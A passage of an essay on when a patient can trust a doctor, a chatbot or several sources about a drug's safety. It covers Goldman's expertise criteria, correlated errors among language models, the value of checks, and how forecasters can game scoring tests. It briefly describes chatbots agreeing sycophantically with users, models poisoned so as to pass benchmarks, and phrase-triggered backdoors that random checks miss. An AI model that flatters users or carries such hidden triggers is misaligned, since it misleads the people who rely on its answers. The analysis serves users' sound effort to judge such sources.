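How much tampering it takes to cancel the default depends on how sure she needs to be. If she wants to be 95% sure before taking the drug, a "yes" stops being enough once more than about 5% of sources are corrupt. If she only needs to be 75% sure, a "yes" is enough until almost two-thirds are corrupt. Even when half the sources are corrupt, a "yes" still gives her some evidence.

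Guerrero suspects that the default seldom applies to experts. He is concerned with what he calls strategic expertise, where both sides know that the expert knows far more, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. His examples include doctors with patients and lawyers with clients. He compares testimony in such situations to perception in a fun house, and he sides with Fricker in asking for independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy. He also gives examples of experts enlisted to mislead the public, including those who worked for the tobacco and beryllium industries.

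Guerrero also admits that nobody has good data on how common these situations are. A conflict of interest gives an expert a motive to mislead, but we can't infer from it how often the expert does so. A doctor who has accepted a free lunch from a drug manufacturer probably still gives sound advice about most drugs. His argument is strongest when the patient knows about a particular interest, such as a payment for prescribing this pill, and weaker when she knows only that doctors, like everyone else, have interests.

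Another weakness of the default is that it permits belief when there are no warning signs, and a competent tamperer will try to leave none. Some non-reductionists therefore require hearers to watch for defeaters as well as have none, but this helps only when a careful hearer would find something.

### Whether the default extends to a chatbot

The usual defences of the default are about people. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis, points out that philosophers generally define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite Fricker's recent work on AI testimony as an example of scepticism about whether AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions as humans do.

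For other philosophers the problem is responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that a person who asserts something in public ought to stake their reputation on it. A chatbot has no equivalent of the licence a doctor can lose for lying about a drug. Its developer does have a reputation, but declines at least part of the responsibility by warning users that answers may be wrong.

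A chatbot's answers derive from human testimony, since people wrote most of the text it learned from. When people talk, they can challenge and correct each other, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this history supports a model's output only if the corrections survive the selection of text and the training. The paper predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than they preserve who said something, where it came from, or what counted against it. If so, the model could retain a confident claim about the patient's drug and lose the objection that followed it.

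*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that a language model has no internal mechanism for forming or revising beliefs, and that it separates likely from unlikely continuations of a text rather than true from false ones. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the output is unreliable. For example, training that rewards correct answers in mathematics makes the likely continuation true more often. Marchal and colleagues take the reliabilist view that an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. People are similarly right to trust a good thermometer, even though it has no beliefs.

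Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible*, defends a "technological testimony" that does not take humans as its model. The paper discusses the philosopher Ori Freiman, who places AI testimony between what people say and what instruments show. The label matters less to the patient than whether her usual methods of judging a source still work. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, compares those methods with what a chatbot's reader can do and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. Reid's sense of when not to trust someone, for instance, developed among people, who may hesitate or look uncomfortable when they lie.

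Marchal and colleagues note that institutions also support the credibility of human experts, through peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty. They argue that AI systems will need their own infrastructure for this.

The case for extending the default to chatbots is therefore weak, and premise 1 is about right for them if "reason" means evidence. She should have some evidence that this chatbot answers questions like hers well. This is a modest requirement, much like the one she would apply to a new blood-pressure monitor, and she can meet it without settling whether the chatbot believes anything.

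### Whether every source could be corrupt at once

Premise 2 is true of each source on its own. Someone could have bribed the doctor, planted the web page or altered the register. But that doesn't make it likely that someone corrupted all of them in the same direction. If four sources each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all four were corrupt would be 1 in 10,000 (0.1^4).

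The direction of the tampering matters because tamperers have different aims. The manufacturer wants the patient to hear that the drug is safe, while a competitor might want her to hear that it destroys the liver. If each corrupts one of her sources, the sources will disagree, and she will have reason to look further.

For all her sources to mislead her in the same way, something has to connect them. It could be a wide conspiracy, but the conspirators would have to recruit or deceive more people for each source, including foreign regulators and the liver clinics that treat the injured. It could also be a weak point the sources share, such as a study they all rely on. Surgisphere misled doctors around the world through a single study, without bribing any of them, but it did not control the Australian death count that helped expose it.

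A perfect conspiracy is still possible, so the patient can't be certain. But premise 1 requires only a reason, and the remote possibility that every source is corrupt doesn't cancel the evidence she gets from sources that nobody is likely to have corrupted together. It is difficult to estimate how closely her sources are connected, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is useless if the doctor and the chatbot both relied on the same trial.

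Levy offers the sceptic more support. He thinks the usual tests for choosing between experts only extend trust from sources a person already accepts to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the manufacturer's website can use it to check the doctor and do worse than if she had checked nothing. On this view, she can't judge all her sources from a neutral position. But she can compare them with what she sees and remembers, and drop a source that keeps conflicting with it.

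Premise 3 survives in a limited form.

### What a check is worth

Since she can't have certainty, the patient has to decide whether a further check is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has corrupted the answer, and acting on a corrupt answer would cost her $10,000 in treatment and lost wages. Her expected loss from relying on it unchecked is 2% of $10,000, or $200. A check that catches 80% of corrupt answers would save her 80% of that:

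0.02 × 10,000 × 0.80 = 160

She should spend up to $160 on the check, counting the value of her time and trouble. A second opinion is therefore worth getting at $100 but not at $300.

This calculation assumes that she avoids the whole loss whenever the check catches a corrupt answer, and that the check never raises a false alarm. If the check flagged 5% of clean answers, and each false alarm cost her $500 in needless appointments, the check would be worth about $25 less. It would be worth nothing if she planned to take the drug regardless of the result.

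The value of a check rises in proportion to the stakes. At the same 2%, checking advice that could cost her $100 is worth $1.60, so she shouldn't spend an afternoon on it. If a corrupt answer could cost her $1 million, the same check is worth $16,000.

Relying on no one is also risky, though in the argument it counted as the safe choice. If she refuses the drug because she can't be sure of anybody, her blood pressure stays high, and with it her risk of a stroke. Suppose that going without the drug would cost her $500 on average. Taking it on an unchecked answer has an expected cost of $200. Checking first lowers that to $140, which is the $100 fee plus $40 for the risk that the check would miss.

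Nobody gives her the 2% figure, but she may not need an exact one. The $100 check pays for itself whenever the chance of corruption is above 1.25%, since 1.25% of $10,000, times 0.80, is $100. She only has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold. If she thinks it is between 3% and 10%, she should buy the check without trying to narrow the range. This also limits the sceptic's next objection, that her estimate came from sources someone could have corrupted, because a false estimate changes her decision only if it moves her across the threshold.

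If her range falls on both sides of the line, she can average the possibilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks the chance of corruption is probably 2%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the drug's maker has been buying influence widely, which would raise it to 30%. The average is 4.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%), which makes the check worth $384. The small chance of a much worse situation more than doubles the value of checking, even though her best guess is still 2%.

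She may feel unable to estimate the chance that the answer is corrupt. One rule for such cases is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If she buys the check and the answer was clean, her regret is the fee. If she skips it and the answer was corrupt, her regret is the $8,000 that the check would have saved her on average, minus the fee. Under this rule, she would buy any check that costs less than $4,000. She would do the same if she thought the chance of corruption was 50%, which is far too pessimistic for most questions she asks a doctor. She will usually do better with a rough estimate, even one with a wide range, than with none.

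The 80% may be less certain than the 2%, because a tamperer can lower it. Suppose he knows that worried patients call the manufacturer's helpline, and he has told the staff what to say. If the call catches only 10% of corrupt answers, it is worth $20. A check he hasn't prepared for that catches 50% is worth $100.

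## What a user can check about a source, and when agreement helps

A patient who decides to get a further check still has to choose one, and she can't rerun the drug's trial. Goldman asked what a layperson can use instead when two experts contradict each other, and he listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate the two, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

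Suppose that this time the doctor calls the drug safe and the chatbot says it injures too many livers. The first four kinds of evidence can each help her decide whom to believe. (The fifth, the track record, is the subject of the next section.)

### How well each of them argues

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't find out whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. If the doctor says that the raised liver enzymes in the trial had no clinical importance, the patient can't tell whether that is true. If the chatbot says the main trial lasted only two weeks, she can look that up in the trial report.

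She may also learn something from an argument she can't follow. Suppose the chatbot has a reply to each of the doctor's points, but the doctor has none to the chatbot's. She can't tell whether the replies are good, but the best explanation for the difference may be that the chatbot has better information. Goldman counts this difference as inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to how quickly and smoothly someone replies, because a witness can be coached to do both.

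Guerrero doubts even the first sign. A coach can train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, including those the expert can't answer, and an audience that can't follow the content won't notice.

A chatbot is fluent without any coaching. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children.

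The advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

A person with an immediate reply to everything has usually spent years on the subject, while a chatbot can reply as readily when its information is wrong. A persuasive chatbot does have a lot of relevant text to draw on, but its persuasiveness is evidence that it is right only if it could not have argued the other side equally well. If an instruction from a drug's manufacturer would have led it to make just as good a case that the drug is safe, a good argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way.

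The patient can test this by opening a new chat and asking for the best case for the opposite answer. If both cases convince her, she should ignore how convincing they are and keep only the facts she can check. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so their results don't show that people were misled. Some may have changed their minds because they learned something true from the AI.

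### Credentials, ratings and interests

Goldman treats degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because established experts have examined the holder and found that he knows what they think he should. These credentials protect a patient from only some bad sources.

*Misplaced trust in expertise*, a philosophy paper on why people believe debunked claims, argues that many of these people trust the wrong experts. It describes three types: fake experts, who lack the competence they claim; epistemic trespassers, who are experts in some other field; and rogue experts, who are competent but keep giving unreliable advice on a subject.

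Checking credentials is a good way to expose fake experts. Anyone can quickly find out that Del Bigtree, who campaigns against vaccines, is a television producer with no medical training. Checking is less useful against someone like Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine and whom the paper names among the promoters of false claims about Covid-19 vaccines.

Guerrero separates four questions about a supposed expert: whether he has expertise, whether he has more than a rival, whether he is saying what he believes, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Credentials help answer the first and sometimes the second, but they are little help in judging whether he is sincere. They can also be worthless, because some institutions exist to hand out impressive titles, some rankings rate anyone who pays as excellent, and professional bodies are often slow to expel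 members.

A chatbot has no licence, and the nearest equivalents are its test scores and its developer's reputation. Test scores did not reveal the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' models. A score also applies only to the version and instructions that were tested, and the patient's chatbot may have different ones.

A source's interests are often easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been testing better drugs, but the gap is wide enough that the patient should ask who paid for the trial her doctor relies on.

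Asking whether an expert has an interest is less useful when every available expert has one. People already know that salespeople and politicians want to be believed, so they learn little from a declaration of interest. Guerrero suggests that we should, where possible, give experts a stake in being right. For example, at the start of 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' systems were on a flight. A doctor who takes the new drug himself offers similar evidence, if the patient can confirm that he does.

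### Signs of trustworthiness that a manipulator can copy

People deciding whom to trust look mainly for ability, goodwill and integrity, according to a 1995 review by Roger Mayer and colleagues. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) describes how manipulators fake all three.

A manipulator may try to show goodwill by telling his followers that they are more intelligent than other people, or that he is protecting them from a hidden danger. He may try to show integrity by telling emotional stories about what he has sacrificed for his principles. Ability is harder to fake because careful people check it, so he may try to influence how they check it.

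One of Porter's examples is the American radio host Alex Jones, who claimed in 2015 that the US government had used bombs that turn people gay on its own troops. He told new listeners to type "pentagon tested gay bomb" into a search engine. Those who did found reports from the BBC and *The Guardian* that the American military had once considered such a weapon. Neither organisation reported that anyone had used it, but a listener could easily conclude that reliable news organisations had confirmed Jones's story.

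In another of Porter's examples, the Flat Earth Society invites visitors to work through a calculation that seems to show that nobody could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore if the Earth were round. It then shows them such a photograph. A visitor can check the arithmetic and feel that she has proved the Earth is flat. The usual explanation for the photograph is that air bends light, which can bring a skyline beyond the horizon into view.

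In both cases, the manipulator chose how the person checked. If the drug's brochure tells the patient which phrase to search for, she should use different words. She should also compare what she finds with the exact claim, since a report on a similar claim can look like confirmation.

A chatbot can show the same signs, because its operator can instruct it to sound warm, praise the user's questions and mention its own limits. A doctor has to give up time to be patient, but a chatbot doesn't, so its kind tone is almost no evidence that anyone has the patient's interests at heart.

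Porter relies on examples, so his paper shows that these techniques exist but not how often they work. He also argues that fact-checking often fails once someone trusts a manipulator, because sources that contradict the manipulator then look unreliable. But in a 2017 study that Porter cites, supporters of Donald Trump believed his false statements less after a correction.

### Whether the checks can create trust or only extend it

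Levy draws a more general conclusion. He agrees that Goldman's criteria point to reliable experts and that people already use them. His objection is that laypeople can't use them well enough to settle the disputes in which they most need help, such as the one over climate change, where both sides have fluent speakers with impressive qualifications. Applying each criterion there raises a further question:

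| Evidence | What the layperson would also have to judge |
|---|---|
| Argument | Whether the replies are sound or only smooth |
| Agreement | Whether the experts formed their views separately enough, or followed one another |
| Ratings and credentials | Which institutions and raters deserve trust |
| Interests | Whether grants and prestige distort one side as much as industry money distorts the other |

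These questions take expertise to answer. Levy compares a layperson who tries to answer them to an expert who gives verdicts outside his own field. Someone who can explain how viruses evolve usually isn't qualified to judge whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Levy argues that if we are wary of his opinion on lockdowns, we should be at least as wary of a layperson's opinion about which experts are right.

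Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. The patient trusts the medical school, so she trusts the doctor who studied there. People who reject climate science also look at credentials, but they trust different institutions.

Levy is probably right that long-running disputes are hard for laypeople to settle. He argues that if laypeople could settle one with a check, someone would already have done so. By the same reasoning, checks may work where no organised opponent has prepared for them, as with most questions a patient asks her doctor. For example, the doctor may have missed a new warning on a drug's label, and the patient can show it to him.

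Some checks also require no medical knowledge, such as comparing Surgisphere's count of Australian deaths with the national total. The comparison is evidence even though, as Levy could point out, it relies on trust in whoever compiled the national total.

His objection is most serious for a person whose trusted sources are all under the same influence. Each would vouch for the others, and nothing she looked up through them would reveal the problem. She would need evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as seeing one of their predictions fail.

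### What a second "yes" adds

Now suppose that the doctor and the chatbot both call the drug safe. Goldman's analysis shows how much the second "yes" should count. It has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on the first answer:

P(chatbot says yes, given that the doctor says yes and the drug is safe) ÷ P(chatbot says yes, given that the doctor says yes and the drug is unsafe)

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe everything he says. The probability that a follower agrees is 100% whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

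Agreement can be worthless even if it isn't automatic. If the chatbot would agree with the doctor 80% of the time when he was right and 80% when he was wrong, the ratio would still be 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". A patient who begins with "My doctor says this drug is safe, is that right?" may get this kind of agreement, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

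The second source is useful only if it is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source may have reached its view separately, as when two laboratories run separate experiments, or it may have examined the first source's reasons for faults. A second doctor who checks the liver data for problems adds evidence even if the first doctor gave him the report.

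Counting how many experts agree can therefore mislead. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same colleagues. In his view, a small group of reliable experts who think for themselves can outweigh a larger group that follows a leader.

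Levy thinks laypeople can't judge independence either. Scientists have to rely on one another, since no one can repeat every colleague's work, and you need to know a field to tell sensible reliance from herd behaviour. Citation counts aren't enough to tell them apart, because researchers mostly cite people their own community takes seriously.

The patient, however, only needs to know whether one false study or one company's money could have produced both answers. Asking each source where its information came from can often help her find out.

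Guerrero notes that a consensus is better evidence when the experts don't all have the same incentives, because one motive is then less likely to explain all their answers.

### Why unanimous agreement can weaken the case

The value of agreement depends on whether the sources share a weakness. Suppose each source calls 90% of safe drugs safe, but also 10% of unsafe ones. One "safe" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the sources make their mistakes independently, two such verdicts have a combined ratio of 81, and three have a ratio of 729.

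Now add a 5% chance that a single corruption, such as a false study, has reached every source and makes them all say "safe" whatever the truth is. If *n* sources all say yes, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^n) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n)

The last column of the table assumes that the patient began with even odds.

| Sources, all saying "safe" | Ratio if fully independent | Ratio with a 5% shared risk | Probability that the drug is safe, with the shared risk |
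|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 2 | 81 | 13.8 | 93% |
| 3 | 729 | 14.6 | 94% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 12.2 | 92% |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 7.6 | 88% |

The third source adds almost nothing, and each "yes" from the fourth onwards weakens the case. The ratio can never reach 20, because corruption has a 5% chance of making every source call the drug safe even if it is unsafe.

The ratio falls because honest sources sometimes make mistakes. If the drug is safe, ten honest sources will all say so only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Corrupted sources always agree, so ten answers of "safe" raise the probability that the sources are corrupt from 5% to about 23%.

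Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. Encryption software, for instance, tests whether a large number is prime by repeating a check many times. Each pass is supposed to reduce the chance of error, but repetition doesn't help if a fault in the computer affects every run. Gunn and colleagues calculated that some published analyses had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2^80, or about a trillion trillion.

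The idea is much older than the mathematics. According to the Talmud, a defendant in a capital case goes free if every judge votes to convict him.

In this model, a single dissenter can make the majority far more credible. If four sources say "safe" and one says "unsafe", the ratio is 729, compared with 12.2 when all five say "safe", because corruption would have made the dissenter agree. A real patient shouldn't rely on that figure, since a clever tamperer could arrange for one source to disagree mildly, and honest sources rarely make their mistakes independently. Still, one dissenting doctor among many should trouble her less than she might expect, and she should be more curious when nobody on a long list of experts expresses any doubt.

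To learn much more, she has to reduce the shared risk. Reducing it from 5% to 1% would raise the ratio for three agreeing sources from 14.6 to about 67.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Asking several chatbots the same question is quick, but their agreement is a limited check because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

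Some of the overlap has an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A user who consulted both would have gained little from the second opinion.

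Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a user who compares two of them may be less likely to notice the mistakes they still make.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied widely between questions, and sometimes all 37 models chose the same answer. In a few of these cases, the answer key may be wrong and the models right.

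*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

A user seldom knows which model is best for her question, so she can't just switch to it. But when one chatbot disagrees with the others, its reasons are worth looking at, because for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. She can't tell from the vote alone whether the dissenting chatbot is right.

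The patient's question, "Is it safe?", has only one wrong answer, so any two chatbots that get it wrong will agree. The figures for shared wrong answers therefore don't apply directly to it. She needs to know how often chatbots are wrong together, and the poor result of the majority vote suggests that this happens far more often than it would by chance.

AI systems can also mislead one another. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents read a shared feed of accurate fragments that suggested a false conclusion. The system still accepted that conclusion more than half the time, whether the agents took a majority vote or another model reviewed the case with access to the original material. The agents could give different explanations that all depended on the same unverified connection. As they summarised one another's reports,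 their agreement became easier to see than its common source. The paper recommends that such systems record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

### When one AI cites another

A user who follows an AI's citations doesn't always reach a separate source. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its Grok model writes. Some of the articles were copied almost word for word from Wikipedia. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen test questions.

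Suppose ChatGPT tells the patient that the drug is safe and cites a Grokipedia article. If she then asks Grok and it agrees, that answer may come from the same model family that wrote the article. If she checks Wikipedia instead, she may find the paragraph that Grok copied. Either way, she would think she had three sources when she might have only one.

Articles written by people can create the same illusion. For example, the journal article that cited the fake bixonimania preprint looked like a second source for the disease.

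### How to find two sources with different origins

Finding a source that doesn't share the first one's weakness is worth some trouble. Suppose two sources each have a 5% risk of corruption, but nothing that corrupts one would corrupt the other. If both answer "safe", the likelihood ratio is 6.2 × 6.2, or about 39, which is five times the ratio for ten sources that share a single risk.

The patient can start by asking the doctor and the chatbot what their answers are based on. If both name the same trial, she has only one piece of evidence. If the doctor says he looked the drug up with an AI tool, she can ask which one. If either cites a review article, she can check which trials it covers and who paid for them.

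She can then look for a different kind of evidence. Trials compare people who take the drug with people who don't, while medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. A manufacturer that hid liver injuries in its trial would have much more trouble hiding them in reports from hundreds of clinics. These reports can't give her a reliable injury rate, because many cases go unreported and some reported cases have other causes. But a cluster of liver failures would be a reason to doubt the trial.

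A patient who wants a second opinion on a drug should choose the second source herself. Guerrero proposes selecting experts at random from a public database, so that no one with a stake in the answer can pick experts who favor their side. A patient can't poll a hundred specialists, but she can ask a pharmacist who has no connection with her doctor, rather than an expert recommended on the manufacturer's website. It also helps to find someone who would lose money if the drug were harmful, such as an insurer that pays for liver treatment.

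If she mentions the first answer in her question, the second source may go along with it. She can first ask about the drug's effect on the liver without saying what she has heard, then show the second source the first one's reasons and ask what is wrong with them. That gives her both of Goldman's routes to independence.

She can check her own liver without relying on the published sources. A blood test before she starts the drug and another after three months would show whether her liver enzymes had risen. No false study or planted web page could change the results, though they couldn't show whether the drug injures one person in 1,000.

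## What a track record can show

A blood test can show the patient how her liver is doing, but not whether to believe her doctor or her chatbot the next time she asks. To judge that, she could look at how often each has been right before, which is the last of the five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. Huang observes in *Track Records* that philosophers often treat this as the gold standard for judging expertise. They tend to assume that the only difficulty is getting a record and understanding it.

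### Scoring a forecaster

If a doctor says that a patient has a 20% chance of developing a cough, neither outcome proves the doctor wrong. Scoring the doctor requires a set of forecasts. Suppose three doctors each estimate the chance that a new drug will cause a cough in each of the same ten patients, and two of the patients develop one.

To score calibration, we group the patients who got the same forecast and square the gap between that forecast and the share of the group who coughed. The calibration score is the average of these squared gaps over all ten patients. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between each individual patient's forecast and what happened, counting a cough as 1 and no cough as 0. On both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect.

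| Doctor | Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% for four patients, including the two who coughed; 0% for the other six | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 90% for the two who coughed; 10% for the other eight | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Doctor A's forecast misses by 0.8 for each patient who coughed and by 0.2 for each of the others, which gives the Brier score:

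(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated, since she said 20% and two in ten patients coughed. But she only stated the base rate, the overall share of patients who cough, so her forecast can't help an individual patient decide whether the drug is a bad choice. Doctor C is by far the most useful of the three, despite being the worst calibrated.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where rainy and sunny days alternate. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and the other gives 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every sunny one. They are equally well calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that got the same forecast. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test experts by the Brier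 score rather than by calibration alone.

Calibration can't reveal that a truth has been withheld. Suppose a gene determines who coughs, and the manufacturer has hidden from Doctor A the study that found this. If she reasons perfectly from everything else, she will tell every patient that the chance of a cough is 20%, and she will stay calibrated for as long as anyone keeps score. Comparing her Brier score with that of someone who has read the study could reveal that she is missing something. Her score of 0.16 isn't enough on its own, because it would be the best possible score if coughs struck patients at random.

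Calibration is still useful. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that a person who acts on calibrated forecasts as they stand will do at least as well in the long run as she would have by any rule for reading them differently, whatever she stands to gain or lose within fixed limits. Poor calibration is also easy to repair. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a user can read his next "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart show that correcting each forecast by its past record eliminates the loss from poor calibration over time, even if the weather follows no pattern. But Doctor A could not learn about the gene from such a correction.

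Experts can score worse than someone who knows nothing. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, cancer researchers estimated the chances that five repeated experiments would confirm the original results. None of the five did, and the average Brier score over 773 forecasts was 0.40 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts were too optimistic about these experiments, but all 773 forecasts concerned the same five, so one or two successes would have changed the average score considerably.

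*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that everyone looks good on an easy test, including people with no expertise, and suggests giving novices the same test for comparison. A chatbot that gets 95% of questions about a drug right has shown little expertise if a student with the drug's leaflet gets 94%.

### What 300 clean checks can rule out

Suppose the patient picks 300 of the chatbot's answers at random, checks each against something other than the chatbot, and finds nothing wrong. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest failure rate that remains plausible. After *n* random checks without a failure, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If 1% of the answers were corrupt, she would have only about a 5% chance of picking 300 clean ones (0.99^300).

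If she initially regarded every rate of corruption from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she can now be about 95% sure that less than 1% of the answers are corrupt. This assumes that she would recognise every corrupt answer she checked. If she would notice only half of them, the limit rises to 2%.

A rate below 1% sounds reassuring, but a tamperer may need to corrupt only one answer. Suppose he has corrupted the answers to one question in every 10,000. The chance that 300 random checks include at least one of them is:

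1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03

She would miss the tampering 97% of the time, and she would need about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the corrupted question is the one about her drug and her liver, the average over all questions doesn't measure her risk. A backdoor triggered by a particular phrase would pass her checks in the same way.

In practice her checks wouldn't be random either. She can confirm the standard dose, the year of approval and whether the tablets contain lactose, but not the rate of serious liver injury, which is why she asked about it. A chatbot could easily be excellent on the questions she can check, because thousands of pages repeat the answers, and poor on the ones she can't.

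Some questions that only an expert can answer now have answers that anyone can check later. Goldman's example is an eclipse. Few people can calculate when one will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The patient could similarly check, for example, what the chatbot said about a drug's safety before regulators ruled on it. Asking today about an old scandal is a much weaker test, because the answer is now widely available online and the chatbot can repeat it even if it couldn't spot a new one.

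Comparing two records also requires knowing how hard the questions were. Huang notes that a top scientist who works only on extremely hard problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. The same is true of a liver specialist who sees the patients other doctors couldn't help.

### How to pass a test without knowing anything

So far nobody has tried to game the score. Economists have also studied forecasters who know the scoring rule and care only about passing.

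*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) calls the forecaster Bob and the tester Alice. Alice first chooses a test, which is a rule for passing or failing Bob based on his forecasts and the weather. Each day Bob states the chance of rain, and then they both see the weather. Bob passes in ignorance if he can use dice, without any knowledge of the weather, to choose forecasts that give him a high chance of passing whatever the weather does. If that chance is 95%, it comes entirely from the dice, so he would fail at most 5% of the time for any sequence of wet and dry days.

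In their simplest example, Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Bob can pass this test without dice. He keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days, counting a forecast of 100% as 1. When the total is below zero he says 100%, when it is above zero he says 0%, and when it is zero he says 50%. The total is never more than a half away from zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

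Calibration seems harder to fake, because the forecasts have to match the weather within each group of days with the same forecast, as well as overall. If Bob followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could keep him from being calibrated by making it rain exactly when his forecast was below 50%. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proves that Bob can become calibrated even against such an opponent if he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

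One way to do it is to choose at random between two forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when Bob said 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days when he said 50%. If he says 40% today, rain will worsen his record and a dry day will improve it, while the reverse is true if he says 50%. If he picks between the two with the right odds, these effects cancel out on average whether it rains or not, except for a small error due to the gap between 40% and 50%, which he can shrink by using finer steps.

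A better test than calibration won't help Alice if it has to pass honest experts. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that if a test lasts a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities, Bob can pass it without knowing anything about those probabilities.

The proof again imagines an opponent who controls the weather and wants Bob to fail. If the opponent had to reveal his plan first, including the odds of any dice he used, Bob could forecast those odds. They would be the true probabilities, so he would very probably pass. According to the minimax theorem, a player in such a game loses nothing by going first, provided both players may randomise. Bob must therefore have a random method that does practically as well even if he commits to it first and the opponent then picks the worst possible weather.

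*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example in which Bob's forecast is tested against Alice's. Bob passes if his forecast gave the weather that occurs a higher probability than hers did. Ten days can be wet or dry in 1,024 different sequences. Bob starts with Alice's forecast, picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the other 1,023. Each of those is now more probable on his forecast than on hers, so he fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, whatever the weather.

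The next two theorems, by Olszewski and Sandroni, removed the time limit. Alice could collect data for as long as she liked and fail Bob on any day, using only the forecasts he had made by then. He could still pass without any relevant knowledge. She also couldn't deter him with a fine for failing. If an informed forecaster would accept the terms, so would an ignorant one, even one who judged every gamble by its worst case.

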